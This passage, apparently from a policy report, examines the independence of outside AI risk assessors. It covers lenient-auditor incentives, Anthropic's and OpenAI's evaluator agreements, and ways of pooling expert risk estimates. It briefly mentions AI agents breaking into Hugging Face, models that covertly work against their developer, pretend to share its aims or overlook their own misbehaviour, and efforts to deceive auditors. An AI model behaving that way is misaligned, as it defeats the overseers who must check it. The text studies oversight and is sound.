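Factories under the new rules also cut their pollution, which was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the other plants about six months after the last audits. A few extremely dirty plants under the old rules account for part of that gap, and capping the most extreme readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14. Most of the improvement was in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants, while the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. This fits the regulator's practice of keeping its harshest penalties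 for plants far above the limit. In the year before the experiment, the regulator had cut off water or electricity to about one plant in ten.

The experiment tested the changes as a package, so it can't show how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy pay began, which suggests that the pay had a separate effect, but Duflo and colleagues did not randomise its timing. They argue that the changes depend on each other. If factories still chose their auditors, auditors would still benefit from a reputation for leniency, despite the back-checks. If auditors were paid more but faced no back-checks, a factory could bribe them. An assigned auditor whose fee did not cover the cost of sampling would still be tempted to invent the readings.

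AI assessors could be assigned and paid in the same way, but back-checks would cover only part of their work. A second team could repeat a test of a model within weeks and compare the scores, but it could not check the final risk estimate that way.

### Credit ratings

Credit ratings are closer to AI risk estimates because both are judgements about rare future events. A company or bank that issues a bond usually pays an agency to rate how likely it is to repay, and a good rating lowers its borrowing costs.

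Duflo and colleagues cite two studies of the resulting conflict of interest. Griffin and Tang (2011) compared two teams inside one agency that judged the same complex debt products. The team that monitored the products was more accurate than the more business-oriented team that issued the ratings, and the gap predicted later downgrades. Strobl and Xia (2011) compared an agency paid by issuers with one paid by investors. The two agencies' ratings of the same companies differed more where the issuer-paid agency plausibly had more business to lose.

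Moody's began charging bond issuers for ratings in 1970, and Standard & Poor's followed in 1974. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012) found that Standard & Poor's rated the same bonds lower than Moody's did while investors were still paying it. After it switched to charging issuers, its ratings rose to match Moody's, but only for bonds that promised high fees or had weak credit. The study doesn't show which ratings were right.

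An issuer could also ask several agencies for a preliminary opinion and pay only the agency whose opinion it liked best. In 2008, New York's attorney general reached an agreement with the agencies under which issuers had to pay upfront. An agency could then give an unwelcome opinion without losing its fee, but the issuer could still choose which rating to use.

### How shopping lowers an honest estimate

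A company can get a low estimate by shopping around for assessors, even if every assessor is honest. Suppose the limit on a model's yearly risk is 0.1%, and the typical qualified assessor would put the risk at 0.2%. Assessors' estimates vary around that figure with a standard deviation of half an order of magnitude, so about two-thirds of them would answer between 0.06% and 0.63%. The company privately consults several assessors and publishes only the lowest answer.

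| Assessors consulted | How far the lowest answer falls below the typical one, on average | Resulting figure | Chance that at least one answer meets the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No difference | 0.20% | 27% |
| 2 | 1.9 times | 0.10% | 47% |
| 3 | 2.6 times | 0.08% | 62% |
| 5 | 3.8 times | 0.05% | 80% |
| 10 | 5.9 times | 0.03% | 96% |

If the published figure is the lowest of five assessors' estimates, it is nearly four times too low on average, and a model that the typical assessor would reject has an 80% chance of passing. (Averages here are on a logarithmic scale, and the calculation assumes that the assessors make independent errors.) Readers who knew how the figure was chosen could correct for it by multiplying by four, but those who see only a single signed report have no reason to do so.

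A company can shop for a low risk estimate by commissioning several and publishing the lowest. If assessors have published before, it can instead read their work and hire the one who tends to be least worried. Assessors who want more work would notice who gets hired. Requiring companies to announce every engagement before the work begins, and to publish every result, would expose the first practice but do nothing about the second. To prevent the second, someone other than the company has to choose the assessor.

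### Anthropic's tiers

In September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" a few days later. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reported, citing two people familiar with the talks, that as recently as October 5 both companies had been seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic replied that this did not describe all of its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods and conclusions. But it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it wasn't asking to approve the full text of reports.

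On October 15, Anthropic announced three tiers of access. Evaluators in the lowest tier conduct narrow investigations and need the company's approval to publish. In the middle tier, they receive more information and can publish without approval, although Anthropic may redact some of it. The highest tier adds access similar to an employee's. METR is the only organisation in that tier, and the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio is in the lowest. Anthropic told Reuters that it would consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom to publish after its current review.

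METR has six people at Anthropic, with company computers, office space and internal tools. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), Anthropic's staff may share information with them as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk. Customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture are off limits. Anthropic can't veto METR's publications but can demand redactions in narrow categories it defined in advance. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what the text contained.

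These terms give Anthropic less control over METR than factories in Gujarat had over their auditors. Anthropic also doesn't pay METR. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites* reports that METR takes no money from AI companies and relies on donations from individuals and philanthropic organisations and on support from public bodies such as Britain's AI Security Institute. But Anthropic still chose METR and granted the access voluntarily.

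Payment is a bigger problem with another Anthropic evaluator, Faculty, which belongs to the consulting firm Accenture. In September, Anthropic named Faculty as its first embedded evaluator. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic and Accenture have each committed at least $1 billion to developing new safeguards together. Yet Anthropic requires its evaluators to hold no stake in the company and not to depend on it financially or operationally, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. Faculty's staff may be honest, but their parent company has a great deal to lose from a quarrel with Anthropic.

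### OpenAI's agreements

OpenAI had already let METR and Redwood Research into its offices twice in the summer of 2026, on tighter terms. From July 21 to August 11, each organisation sent one researcher to examine how OpenAI monitors its AI agents. Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that escorts accompanied the researchers on site and that they worked on devices that never left the building. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public received only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the researchers were not free to disclose that it had done so.

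The second visit concerned the agents that had broken into the AI company Hugging Face in July. OpenAI and the researchers first planned two days of work, which grew to six days over three visits. The researchers noticed gaps in the data and received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit. They told Reuters that they had changed the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of their report after feedback from OpenAI, and that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions apart from confidential information. They also admitted that, when drafting and redacting the report, they had taken into account the risk that developers might stop inviting outsiders in after serious incidents. METR received no fee that could explain this caution, which came from the need for future access.

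On November 16, OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors. The table draws on *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) by Mowshowitz, the blogger called thezvi in earlier sections, and on Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026). A checkpoint is a version of a model saved partway through training, and reinforcement learning is training that rewards a model for successful actions.

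| Assessor | Question and duration | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against OpenAI, and whether anyone would notice; six people for four months | Selected models, checkpoints, code, training data and records; staff whom OpenAI picks | Two reports, with redaction of confidential evidence |
| Goodfire | What models' internal workings reveal about problems in training; ongoing | Internal models and systems | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers, and Goodfire will publish some |
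| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far; a second study of monitoring may follow | Checkpoints and records from that run | OpenAI's standard redactions |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's alignment tests after training are adequate; a study of release decisions follows in 2027 | Models, documents and researchers that OpenAI approves in advance | OpenAI's standard redactions |

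OpenAI's standard practice is to redact confidential information and let assessors disclose whether it made major redactions. Under Apollo's more detailed terms, OpenAI can't remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions. But Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it some other way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal, so the public would learn that an employee's account was missing but not what the employee had said.

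OpenAI's November 2025 post *Strengthening safety with external testing* discusses paying assessors and values them as a protection against "self-confirmation". The marketing firm Stan Ventures summarises the policy as payment in money or subsidised computing power that never depends on whether the results are positive. That removes the most direct incentive to report good results, but the company can still decide whom to hire next time. Larger sums were involved in Goodfire's case. Mowshowitz cites a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down. He thinks Goodfire's assessment looks a lot like contract work for OpenAI, though he welcomes the help.

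### Whether OpenAI kept Altman's promise

On September 12, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match Anthropic's commitment to embedded evaluators with employee-level access. Critics say the November agreements fall well short of that pledge. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI has the final say over much of what the assessors investigate and sets different terms for each assessor. In many cases OpenAI also approves the members of their teams. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's work would be narrower than the alignment assessment METR had proposed in October. METR had wanted independent experimenters to have roughly the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying the same question.

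Mowshowitz also says the agreements don't fulfil the pledge, and notes that OpenAI linked them to the weaker White House accord on AI without mentioning what Altman had promised. But he considers all four assessors credible and gives OpenAI credit for acting voluntarily. OpenAI calls this a first phase and told ITPro that further embedded work would follow (*OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*). If the access widens in 2027, the critics will have judged a pilot too early.

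The narrow terms let readers see where Apollo's assessment stops, which is harder with a team that follows its own judgement through a whole company. Apollo will assess four claims that it and OpenAI stated beforehand, for example that training did not reward models for subverting the company's controls, and will list the questions it couldn't answer. METR can set its own priorities, but only within a single training run. If OpenAI chose a run that happened to have unusually few problems, METR could investigate it perfectly and still give a false impression of the others.

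### Three dismissals

Outside assessors also depend on employees who will talk to them. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. The three said the company had used a pretext to punish them for speaking out about safety or for working with outside researchers, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Two of them had helped investigate the attack on Hugging Face. Balesni wrote that the company accused him in his exit call of "speaking too much to third party safety organizations" and implied that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied.

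OpenAI's research leaders gave a different account, saying that a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information. In a statement quoted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*, they added that the breach went beyond what the three had described in an open letter. They said that OpenAI had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns and that they would not discuss individual cases further. The Wall Street Journal had earlier reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the company believed the researchers had shared confidential information with an outside safety organisation.

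Outsiders can't decide between these accounts without the evidence from the investigation. Mowshowitz writes in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that most commenters outside OpenAI believed the researchers, but those commenters had not seen the evidence either. Balesni feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to end its relationship with METR, but OpenAI signed an agreement with METR six weeks later.

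The dismissals could still affect what assessors learn. The three researchers warned in their letter that former colleagues had become afraid to speak. Even if OpenAI's account is entirely correct, an employee who saw them leave might reasonably conclude that talking to an outsider is dangerous unless a manager has approved every topic. METR has proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff. Under Apollo's agreement, OpenAI picks the employees to be interviewed, and Apollo has to send follow-up questions about confidential information through the company.

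### The companies' reasons for confidentiality

Developers worry mainly that assessors will carry secrets to rivals. Many assessors examine several companies, and a researcher who has learned how one developer trains its models will still know it when working for the next. Malicious actors could also use some of the information. These concerns are reasonable, and critics who want completely open reports rarely explain how a developer would protect the results of very expensive research.

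Some precautions protect secrets without weakening the assessment much. METR keeps its team at Anthropic separate even from colleagues who work with the company on other projects. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes a policy with six levels of confidentiality, the strictest of which limits information to a small group inside METR. The July rule that devices stay on OpenAI's premises had a similar purpose.

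Other precautions interfere more with the assessment. Reuters reported that companies were considering having employees observe the evaluators, which would discourage nervous staff from talking to the evaluators. Anthropic withholds its models' architecture because evaluators may also work for other companies, but architecture can matter for safety. For example, a model that did much of its reasoning without writing it out in readable text would be harder to monitor. Clubic reports that Anthropic generally tries to share such details when the stakes justify it, so METR may learn them in the most important cases, but Anthropic decides which cases those are.

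A person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that the information companies most want to protect often overlaps with what an assessor needs to judge a risk. Better contracts can't remove that overlap, but they can settle who decides a dispute. So far the company always decides, although METR's right to criticise Anthropic's redactions at least makes a bad decision embarrassing. A neutral third party with access to the unredacted text could decide instead, as a judge can inspect a document privately before ruling on whether it must be disclosed.

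### Changing who pays and who chooses

Pooled funding would separate an assessor's income from its findings. Suppose an assessor earns $2 million a year from a developer and hopes to keep the work for five years. If a critical report raises the chance of losing the contract by 30 percentage points, it costs the assessor an expected $3 million. If all developers instead paid a fixed levy into a fund, and the fund paid the assessor the same whatever it found, that cost would disappear.

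A developer that disliked the results could stop contributing to a voluntary fund. Donations avoid this but bring in the donors' preferences. A philanthropist who worries about AI catastrophes may be more willing to renew a grant for alarming work than for reassuring work, and METR's critics could reasonably ask whether its funding pushes its estimates upwards. Assessors also need more than money, and METR's caution in the Hugging Face report shows that an assessor can be reluctant to upset a developer that doesn't pay it.

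Public assignment deals with that reluctance more directly. If a regulator chose the assessor and the law guaranteed access, a developer could not punish an unwelcome report by refusing the next visit. In 2010, the US Senate voted for a board that would assign credit rating agencies to complex debt products, but the final law only ordered a study, and the issuer-pays system survived. One objection was that agencies with guaranteed work would have less reason to do it well. Gujarat addressed this problem by back-checking its auditors and paying them for accuracy. AI regulators could do the same only for the parts of an assessment that someone can repeat.

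Developers would add that they know their own models best. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says that developers may bring in assessors at the times and depths most likely to produce meaningful results. This argument has some merit, since a regulator that knew less about a model might send biologists to examine one whose main danger was hacking. But the regulator could take the developer's advice on timing and expertise without letting it choose the assessor. A more serious objection is that the body assigning assessors could come under political pressure, especially from a government that regards its AI companies as national assets.

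Giving several assessors equal access would make it harder for a company to benefit from choosing a lenient one. If three teams saw the same evidence and one reported a much lower risk, readers would want to know why. OpenAI's four assessors can't provide this check because they study different questions under different terms. If Transluce reports fewer problems than METR, the difference might come from the subject, the access or the assessor. Equal access would take more of the company's staff time and create more opportunities for leaks. It would also help little if the company chose all the assessors for their optimism.

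### Grading the assurance

Developers describe both a week of testing and a year inside the company as external assessment, so readers often can't tell which took place. *Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026), by Miles Brundage and colleagues, proposes four AI Assurance Levels that would show the difference. The lowest is a time-limited audit of a system, and the highest is continuous verification, with methods meant to work even if the company is trying to deceive the auditor. A developer could then claim only as much confidence as the level of its audit supports.

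Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) want a similar scale for access to models. They found that outside evaluators often get limited access, little information and not much time, which makes their conclusions less reliable. European guidance calls for "appropriate" access without defining it. With an agreed scale, evaluators could state in their report that they had, say, full access to the model but only four days and no training records. A developer that offered "deep access" would have to specify the level of access it meant.

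A high assurance level means that an audit was thorough, but the public might take it to mean that the model is safe, even when the audit found severe risk. Companies might also settle for the lowest level that customers accept, or prepare only for what the scale measures. The top level is more a research goal than an available service, because auditors have no proven way to detect every deception by a determined company or its models. Still, developers could adopt grades sooner than the other remedies, because grades need no new regulator or source of money.

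### Insurers with money at stake

An insurer loses money if it underestimates a risk, so its incentive is the opposite of that of an assessor who wants repeat business. Suppose it covers a developer for up to $1 billion of damage and the true chance of a full claim is 0.5% a year, which makes the expected cost $5 million a year. If the insurer believes the developer's figure of 0.1% and charges $1 million, it loses $4 million a year on average. It therefore has good reason to send in its own experts, demand better safeguards or charge more.

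The argument is strongest for harms that are fairly common and that insurers can afford to pay for, such as break-ins by AI agents, and much weaker for catastrophes. If an attack with an AI-designed weapon caused $1 trillion of damage, an insurer with a $1 billion policy limit would lose only 0.1% of the total, and society would bear the rest. The insurer would therefore have no more reason to prevent that attack than one that caused $1 billion of damage. It would have even less reason if the catastrophe would bankrupt it or leave nobody to make a claim.

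Competition for customers could push insurers to accept optimistic estimates during years without claims. Insurers might also refuse to offer cover. In November 2025, the Financial Times reported that several large insurers had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from corporate policies. Developers, meanwhile, have little reason to buy cover for damage that courts might not hold them responsible for. American nuclear law offers a partial solution. It requires plant operators to carry private insurance and contribute to a shared fund after a serious accident, but it also caps their liability, because insurers would not cover the full loss.

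### Too few people to do the work

All these remedies need qualified assessors, and there are few of them. METR takes part in both Anthropic's and OpenAI's programmes, reviewed Anthropic's earlier risk reports and helped to investigate the Hugging Face attack. METR's team at Anthropic and Apollo's team at OpenAI have six people each. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argues that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". Anthropic compares its arrangement to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks, but Krell points out that those examiners work in teams, with rotating staff and decades of practice. His company sells security services and might benefit from more auditing, but a simple calculation supports him. If METR's six people each read 200 conversations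 a day, they would need more than 400 working years to read the 133 million that Anthropic ran without its biological filters.

Assessors therefore hand much of the reading to AI models. METR and Redwood did so in the Hugging Face investigation and acknowledged that AI agents have much worse judgement than human researchers. Ryan Greenblatt, who took part, wrote that the agents' analyses were often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. If an assessor uses a model to search for faults in that same model, the model might also overlook its own misbehaviour.

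More money would help train assessors, but slowly. Anthropic wants evaluators who understand how a test can go wrong, for instance when a model only pretends to share its developer's aims. The people who know this best mostly work for AI developers or have recently left them, and many hold shares in a former employer. A strict rule against past ties would exclude many qualified people. More of them could serve under a weaker rule that required assessors to sell their shares and wait a year before examining a former employer.

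The shortage also gives developers more power over the terms. More than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, have signed a letter demanding that evaluators control their own findings, receive broad access and be protected from retaliation. Assessors could try to secure those conditions by jointly refusing to work without them, since a developer that wants a credible review has only a handful of organisations to ask. But a refusal would leave the model without any outside assessment, and an assessor who cares about safety may accept poor terms to avoid that. Companies are also considering a rule that would stop evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. The rule would protect trade secrets, but METR would have to assign separate staff to Anthropic and OpenAI or, if the rule applied to whole organisations, stop working with one of them.

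## Using several assessors and combining their estimates

Even an assessor with full access and no stake in the release can be wrong. Combining estimates from several assessors helps if they make different mistakes, because estimates that are too high offset estimates that are too low, but it does little if they all make the same mistake.

### How shared errors limit a panel

In the earlier example of a company shopping for assessors, a typical assessor was off by half an order of magnitude, or a factor of about three. If ten such assessors make independent errors, their average (again on a logarithmic scale) is typically off by a factor of only 1.4. But if half the variance in their errors has a common source, such as developer test results that all ten have read, the average is typically off by a factor of 2.3. If weak elicitation made those results too low, for example, all ten estimates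 will be too low, and averaging can't correct that.

If the errors of *n* assessors have a pairwise correlation of ρ, the average of their estimates is as accurate as the average from *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) independent assessors.

| Assessors | Worth if errors are independent | Worth at a correlation of 0.2 | Worth at a correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 2.8 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 10 | 3.6 | 1.8 |
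| 100 | 100 | 4.8 | 2.0 |

If assessors' errors have a correlation of 0.5, a thousand assessors are slightly less informative than two independent ones. Replacing one member of a panel with somebody who thinks differently can therefore help more than adding many who think like the rest.

In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues measured a shared error of this kind. The nonprofit Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks to attempt laboratory tasks and randomly chose which of them could use AI models as well as the internet. Before the results were in, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how people make predictions, asked three groups to forecast what share of the novices would complete the three core tasks. The groups were 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity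 experts and 17 virologists.

| | Internet only | Internet and AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
| Median of all 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The biosecurity experts' median fell between those of the other two groups, so all three groups overestimated both the novices and the AI models. Mixing the groups gave a better forecast than asking virologists alone, but no average of the medians would have been correct. The virologists did worst despite knowing the work best, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard it is for beginners. The groups were small, so the ranking could be partly due to chance.

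A panel on AI risk needs people who would be wrong for different reasons. A virologist and a machine-learning researcher notice different gaps in a risk model, whereas colleagues at one company have usually seen the same internal tests and share an interest in the release. Panelists' prior views also matter. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* reports that in an earlier FRI tournament, the median superforecaster put the risk of human extinction from an engineered pathogen at 0.01% and the median biorisk expert put it at 1%. Whoever chooses the mix of the two groups can therefore change the combined estimate greatly.

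Diversity in access to threat information is the hardest kind to arrange. An intelligence analyst may know of attempted attacks that nobody else on the panel has heard of, but can't explain an estimate based on them to members who lack a security clearance. Those members then have to ignore the estimate or take it on trust.

### A structured elicitation, step by step

In a structured expert elicitation, a facilitator takes the panel through fixed steps so that the most senior or most talkative member doesn't determine the answer. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) used this method to ask nine cybersecurity experts how increasingly capable AI models would change the number of attackers, their chance of success and the damage they caused in one type of ransomware attack on smaller companies.

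The experts first worked alone. For each question they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay in that range. They also wrote down their reasons. A number alone doesn't show whether two experts disagree about the facts or only understood the question differently.

Superforecasters then led an online workshop where the experts discussed each other's estimates and reasons. Afterwards, each expert gave final estimates, working alone as before. Revising in private lets people change their minds without embarrassment, or keep an unpopular view without having to defend it again.

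To combine the answers, the researchers turned each expert's ranges into probability distributions and ran many simulations. Each simulation picked one expert at random and used only that expert's answers. This gave every expert equal weight and kept each expert's related answers together. For instance, an expert who expects many more attackers may also expect each to do less damage.

Each expert had to make about 50 estimates for this single type of attack, and the process could last weeks or months. Some estimates still contained mistakes. One expert gave a figure three times lower than the baseline without AI, apparently having overlooked the baseline, and another gave the same answer for every level of AI ability.

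To save time, Murray and colleagues also had one AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five cybersecurity experts with different backgrounds. Its probability estimates were close to the human experts', but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. The human experts expected a much larger increase in total risk, in some cases more than ten times the model's estimate. The simulated experts agreed with each other more than the humans did, but this is weak evidence that they were right, because they probably share the model's errors. Nobody knows which panel was closer to the truth, but a developer that wanted a low figure would have had reason to prefer the simulated panel, which was also cheaper.

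### Equal votes or weighted votes

Murray and colleagues adapted the Delphi method, in which participants usually stay anonymous and exchange answers and reasons over several rounds without meeting. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues ran a three-round Delphi with 272 AI experts in late 2025. They chose the method because anonymity reduces the influence of status and conformity, and repeated rounds clear up disagreements caused only by misread definitions. On average, the experts gave 18 of 24 types of AI risk at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if organisations and governments took no additional measures.

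Saeri and colleagues gave every expert the same weight. Roger Cooke's classical model, which dates from the late 1980s, gives more weight to experts who do well on calibration questions. These come from the experts' own field, and the organisers know the answers or will soon learn them. For each question, an expert states a median and a range that should contain the answer 90% of the time.

The model scores each expert on statistical accuracy and informativeness. Statistical accuracy measures how plausible it is that the expert's stated probabilities are right. For example, if the truth falls outside seven of an expert's ten 90% ranges, the expert is almost certainly overconfident, because well-chosen ranges would miss that often only about once in 110,000 sets of ten. The informativeness score is higher for narrower ranges. The expert's weight depends on the product of the two scores, and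 an expert whose accuracy falls below a cutoff gets no weight.

Experts need this kind of check. Colson and Cooke report in *Expert elicitation* that fewer than a third of the individual experts were statistically accurate in 33 applications of the model between 2006 and 2015.

It is less certain that weighting improves the combined estimate. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) examined 49 studies with 530 experts, using about 80% of each study's calibration questions to set the weights and the rest to test the result. Weighting had a better combined score than equal weights in 42 of the 49 studies. It produced much narrower ranges but slightly lower statistical accuracy (0.43 on average, against 0.54). *Attribution of global foodborne disease to specific foods* reports the same trade-off in a large World Health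 Organization study of contaminated food, where weighting had the better combined score in 62% of cases.

Earlier tests by other researchers were less favourable to weighting. In *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, Colson and Cooke (2017) report that Clemen found weighting better in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be chance, and that Lin and Cheng found a significant advantage in one analysis but not in a larger one. Colson and Cooke argue that these analyses used a test biased against weighting. Cooke invented the method and so has an interest in its success, though he has made the data public.

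Asking experts for ranges instead of single numbers may be an easier way to improve the combined estimate. Cooke and colleagues found that averaging experts' medians gave errors 1.46 times as large as combining their full distributions with equal weights, and 1.65 times as large as combining them with performance weights. Most of the improvement therefore came from using the ranges. In one study, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 ground beef samples had tested positive for salmonella. The average of their medians was 533, and the true number was 200. Both ways of combining the full distributions gave a median close to 200.

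There are no calibration questions about AI catastrophes, so assessors would have to use questions about other things, such as the result of a laboratory trial or a model's future test scores. The choice of questions could favour people with lower or higher risk estimates. The 15 forecasters who best predicted the Active Site trial gave a median of 0.18% for the risk of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028, compared with 0.3% for all 77, so weighting forecasters by their accuracy on that trial would probably have lowered the combined estimate. Using questions about how quickly AI models would improve at biology tests would have given more weight to people who expected rapid progress, and they may well be more worried.

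Weighting can also let very few people determine the combined estimate. In a medical study, *Palliative Non-Operative Management in Geriatric Hip Fracture Patients*, two of nine participants received 93% of the weight, and the pooled estimates of patients' risk of death fell. Those two may have been the best judges, but a developer that chose the calibration questions might be able to produce a similar result on purpose.

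### How the formula can decide a release

Suppose five assessors put a model's yearly risk of causing a catastrophe at 0.01%, 0.03%, 0.1%, 0.3% and 3%, and the limit is 0.5%. The table shows three common ways to combine their estimates and what happens if one assessor gives a different number. The geometric mean of five numbers is the fifth root of their product.

| Formula | Pooled risk | If the highest estimate were 1% | If the lowest estimate were 0.0001% |
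|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.69% | 0.29% | 0.69% |
| Geometric mean | 0.12% | 0.10% | 0.05% |
| Median | 0.10% | 0.10% | 0.10% |

The model fails if the company uses the mean and passes if it uses either of the other methods. The mean also gives the most worried assessor a veto. With the other four estimates unchanged, raising that assessor's estimate from 2% to 2.1% would change the result from a pass to a fail.

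Even so, there is a good argument for the mean. If each assessor is equally likely to be right, there is a one-in-five chance that the risk is 3%, which alone adds 0.6 percentage points to the expected risk. Someone who cares about the expected number of deaths should count that in full. The geometric mean gives a tenfold disagreement the same weight in either direction, so one dismissive assessor can pull the result down. The median limits the effect of any single extreme answer, but it doesn't reflect how worried the minority is. It would still be 0.1% if the two highest assessors had both said 50%.

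Averaging ranges can be worse still. If one expert is confident that a quantity lies between 0 and 1 and another that it lies between 10 and 11, averaging the ends of their ranges gives 5 to 6, which both of them think is wrong. Combining their distributions would instead give weight to both ranges. Colson and Cooke report that in 18 of 33 studies, a standard statistical test would reject ranges produced by averaging the ends as inaccurate.

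No formula is right for every purpose, so the company should commit to one before it sees any estimates. It should also decide in advance how to treat outliers, because dropping the 3% estimate as implausible would cut the mean to 0.11%. Publishing all five estimates would let a reader who prefers another formula redo the calculation.

### Forecasts of AI-enabled epidemics

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises a survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. The institute recruited the experts from leading molecular biology laboratories, an engineering biology consortium, AI-biosecurity workshops and think tanks. More than three-quarters of the experts had a doctorate, and 59% had expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology. Participants estimated the chance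 that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, deliberately or by accident, and how that chance would change under various assumptions about AI.

| Assumption | Median expert's estimate of the yearly risk |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a written troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
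| The same, but with safeguards on AI models and compulsory screening of DNA orders | 0.4% |

The superforecasters gave similar answers. Both groups expected AI to reach some of these abilities much later than it did. The median participant expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030, but FRI and SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025, within months of the survey.

Taken literally, the experts' answers implied that the yearly risk was now about 1.5%. But when FRI surveyed the 77 forecasters of the Active Site trial later that year, their median for 2028 was again 0.3%. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the panel was different and the new question also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage. The new forecasters may also have been unaware of the test result or not thought it important, or people may overstate how much a hypothetical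 discovery would change their minds. A company that relied on the first panel's conditional estimates would have raised its figure fivefold, while one that asked the second panel would have left it unchanged.

The later panel also disagreed, with a quarter of its members putting the risk at 0.005% or less and a quarter at 1% or more, a 200-fold gap. After they learned that AI models had not measurably helped the novices, 26 of the 65 who answered again lowered their estimates, 30 kept them and nine raised them. The median fell to 0.2%, and the forecasters' estimates of the outbreak risk moved closer together. The forecasters had seen each other's predictions as well as the trial's results, so it isn't clear how much of the convergence came from the trial.

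Righetti (2025), working alone, reached figures of a similar size. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* estimated that, without new safeguards, certain future AI abilities would raise the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker from 0.15% to 1.0%. Six subject experts and five superforecasters reviewed the work, and their median estimates were 0.1% without those abilities and 0.6% with them. Their 90% range for the higher-risk case was 0.1% to 3.3%. The reviewers gave these estimates while reviewing Righetti's report, so their agreement with it is less reassuring than if they had made private estimates before reading it.

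### Who picks the panel and what happens to dissent

In the hypothetical example given earlier, a company lowered its median estimate from 0.2% to 0.05% by consulting three specialists instead of five. Panels are partly self-selected even when the organisers have no interest in the result. For example, Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. People who attend workshops on AI and biological weapons are probably more worried about them than the average biologist, but they have also thought about the problem for longer. Saeri and colleagues received money from the Commonwealth Bank of Australia, which reviewed the study's design but had no influence on the data or the analysis.

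The developer could leave the choice of assessors to a body that doesn't depend on it for money, as with the assignment of outside firms. That body could publish its criteria, draw names at random from a pool of qualified people in each discipline, and report how many declined. If most of those who declined worked for AI companies, or most of those who accepted had campaigned for stricter rules, readers could take that into account.

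A panel's report should also keep the views of members who disagree. If an assessor lowers an estimate from 3% to 0.3% after the discussion, the others may have presented good evidence or may simply have outnumbered that assessor. Publishing both rounds of estimates would show the change, and publishing the written reasons would help readers judge why it happened. Saeri and colleagues released their data and quoted experts' reasons without naming the experts. Anonymity protects people who contradict an employer or a client, but it also hides conflicts of interest, so the organisers could at least state each member's field and type of employer.

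### Whether averaging guesses gives false precision

Critics can object that averaging many guesses produces a number that looks like a measurement. In the Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues, the experts gave AI models with dangerous capabilities a 21.5% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years, with a 95% confidence interval of 16.9 to 26.4%. Such an interval shows how much the average might change with a different sample of similar experts, but not how far the whole profession might be from the truth. Surveying ten times as many people would narrow the interval without making the experts any better informed.

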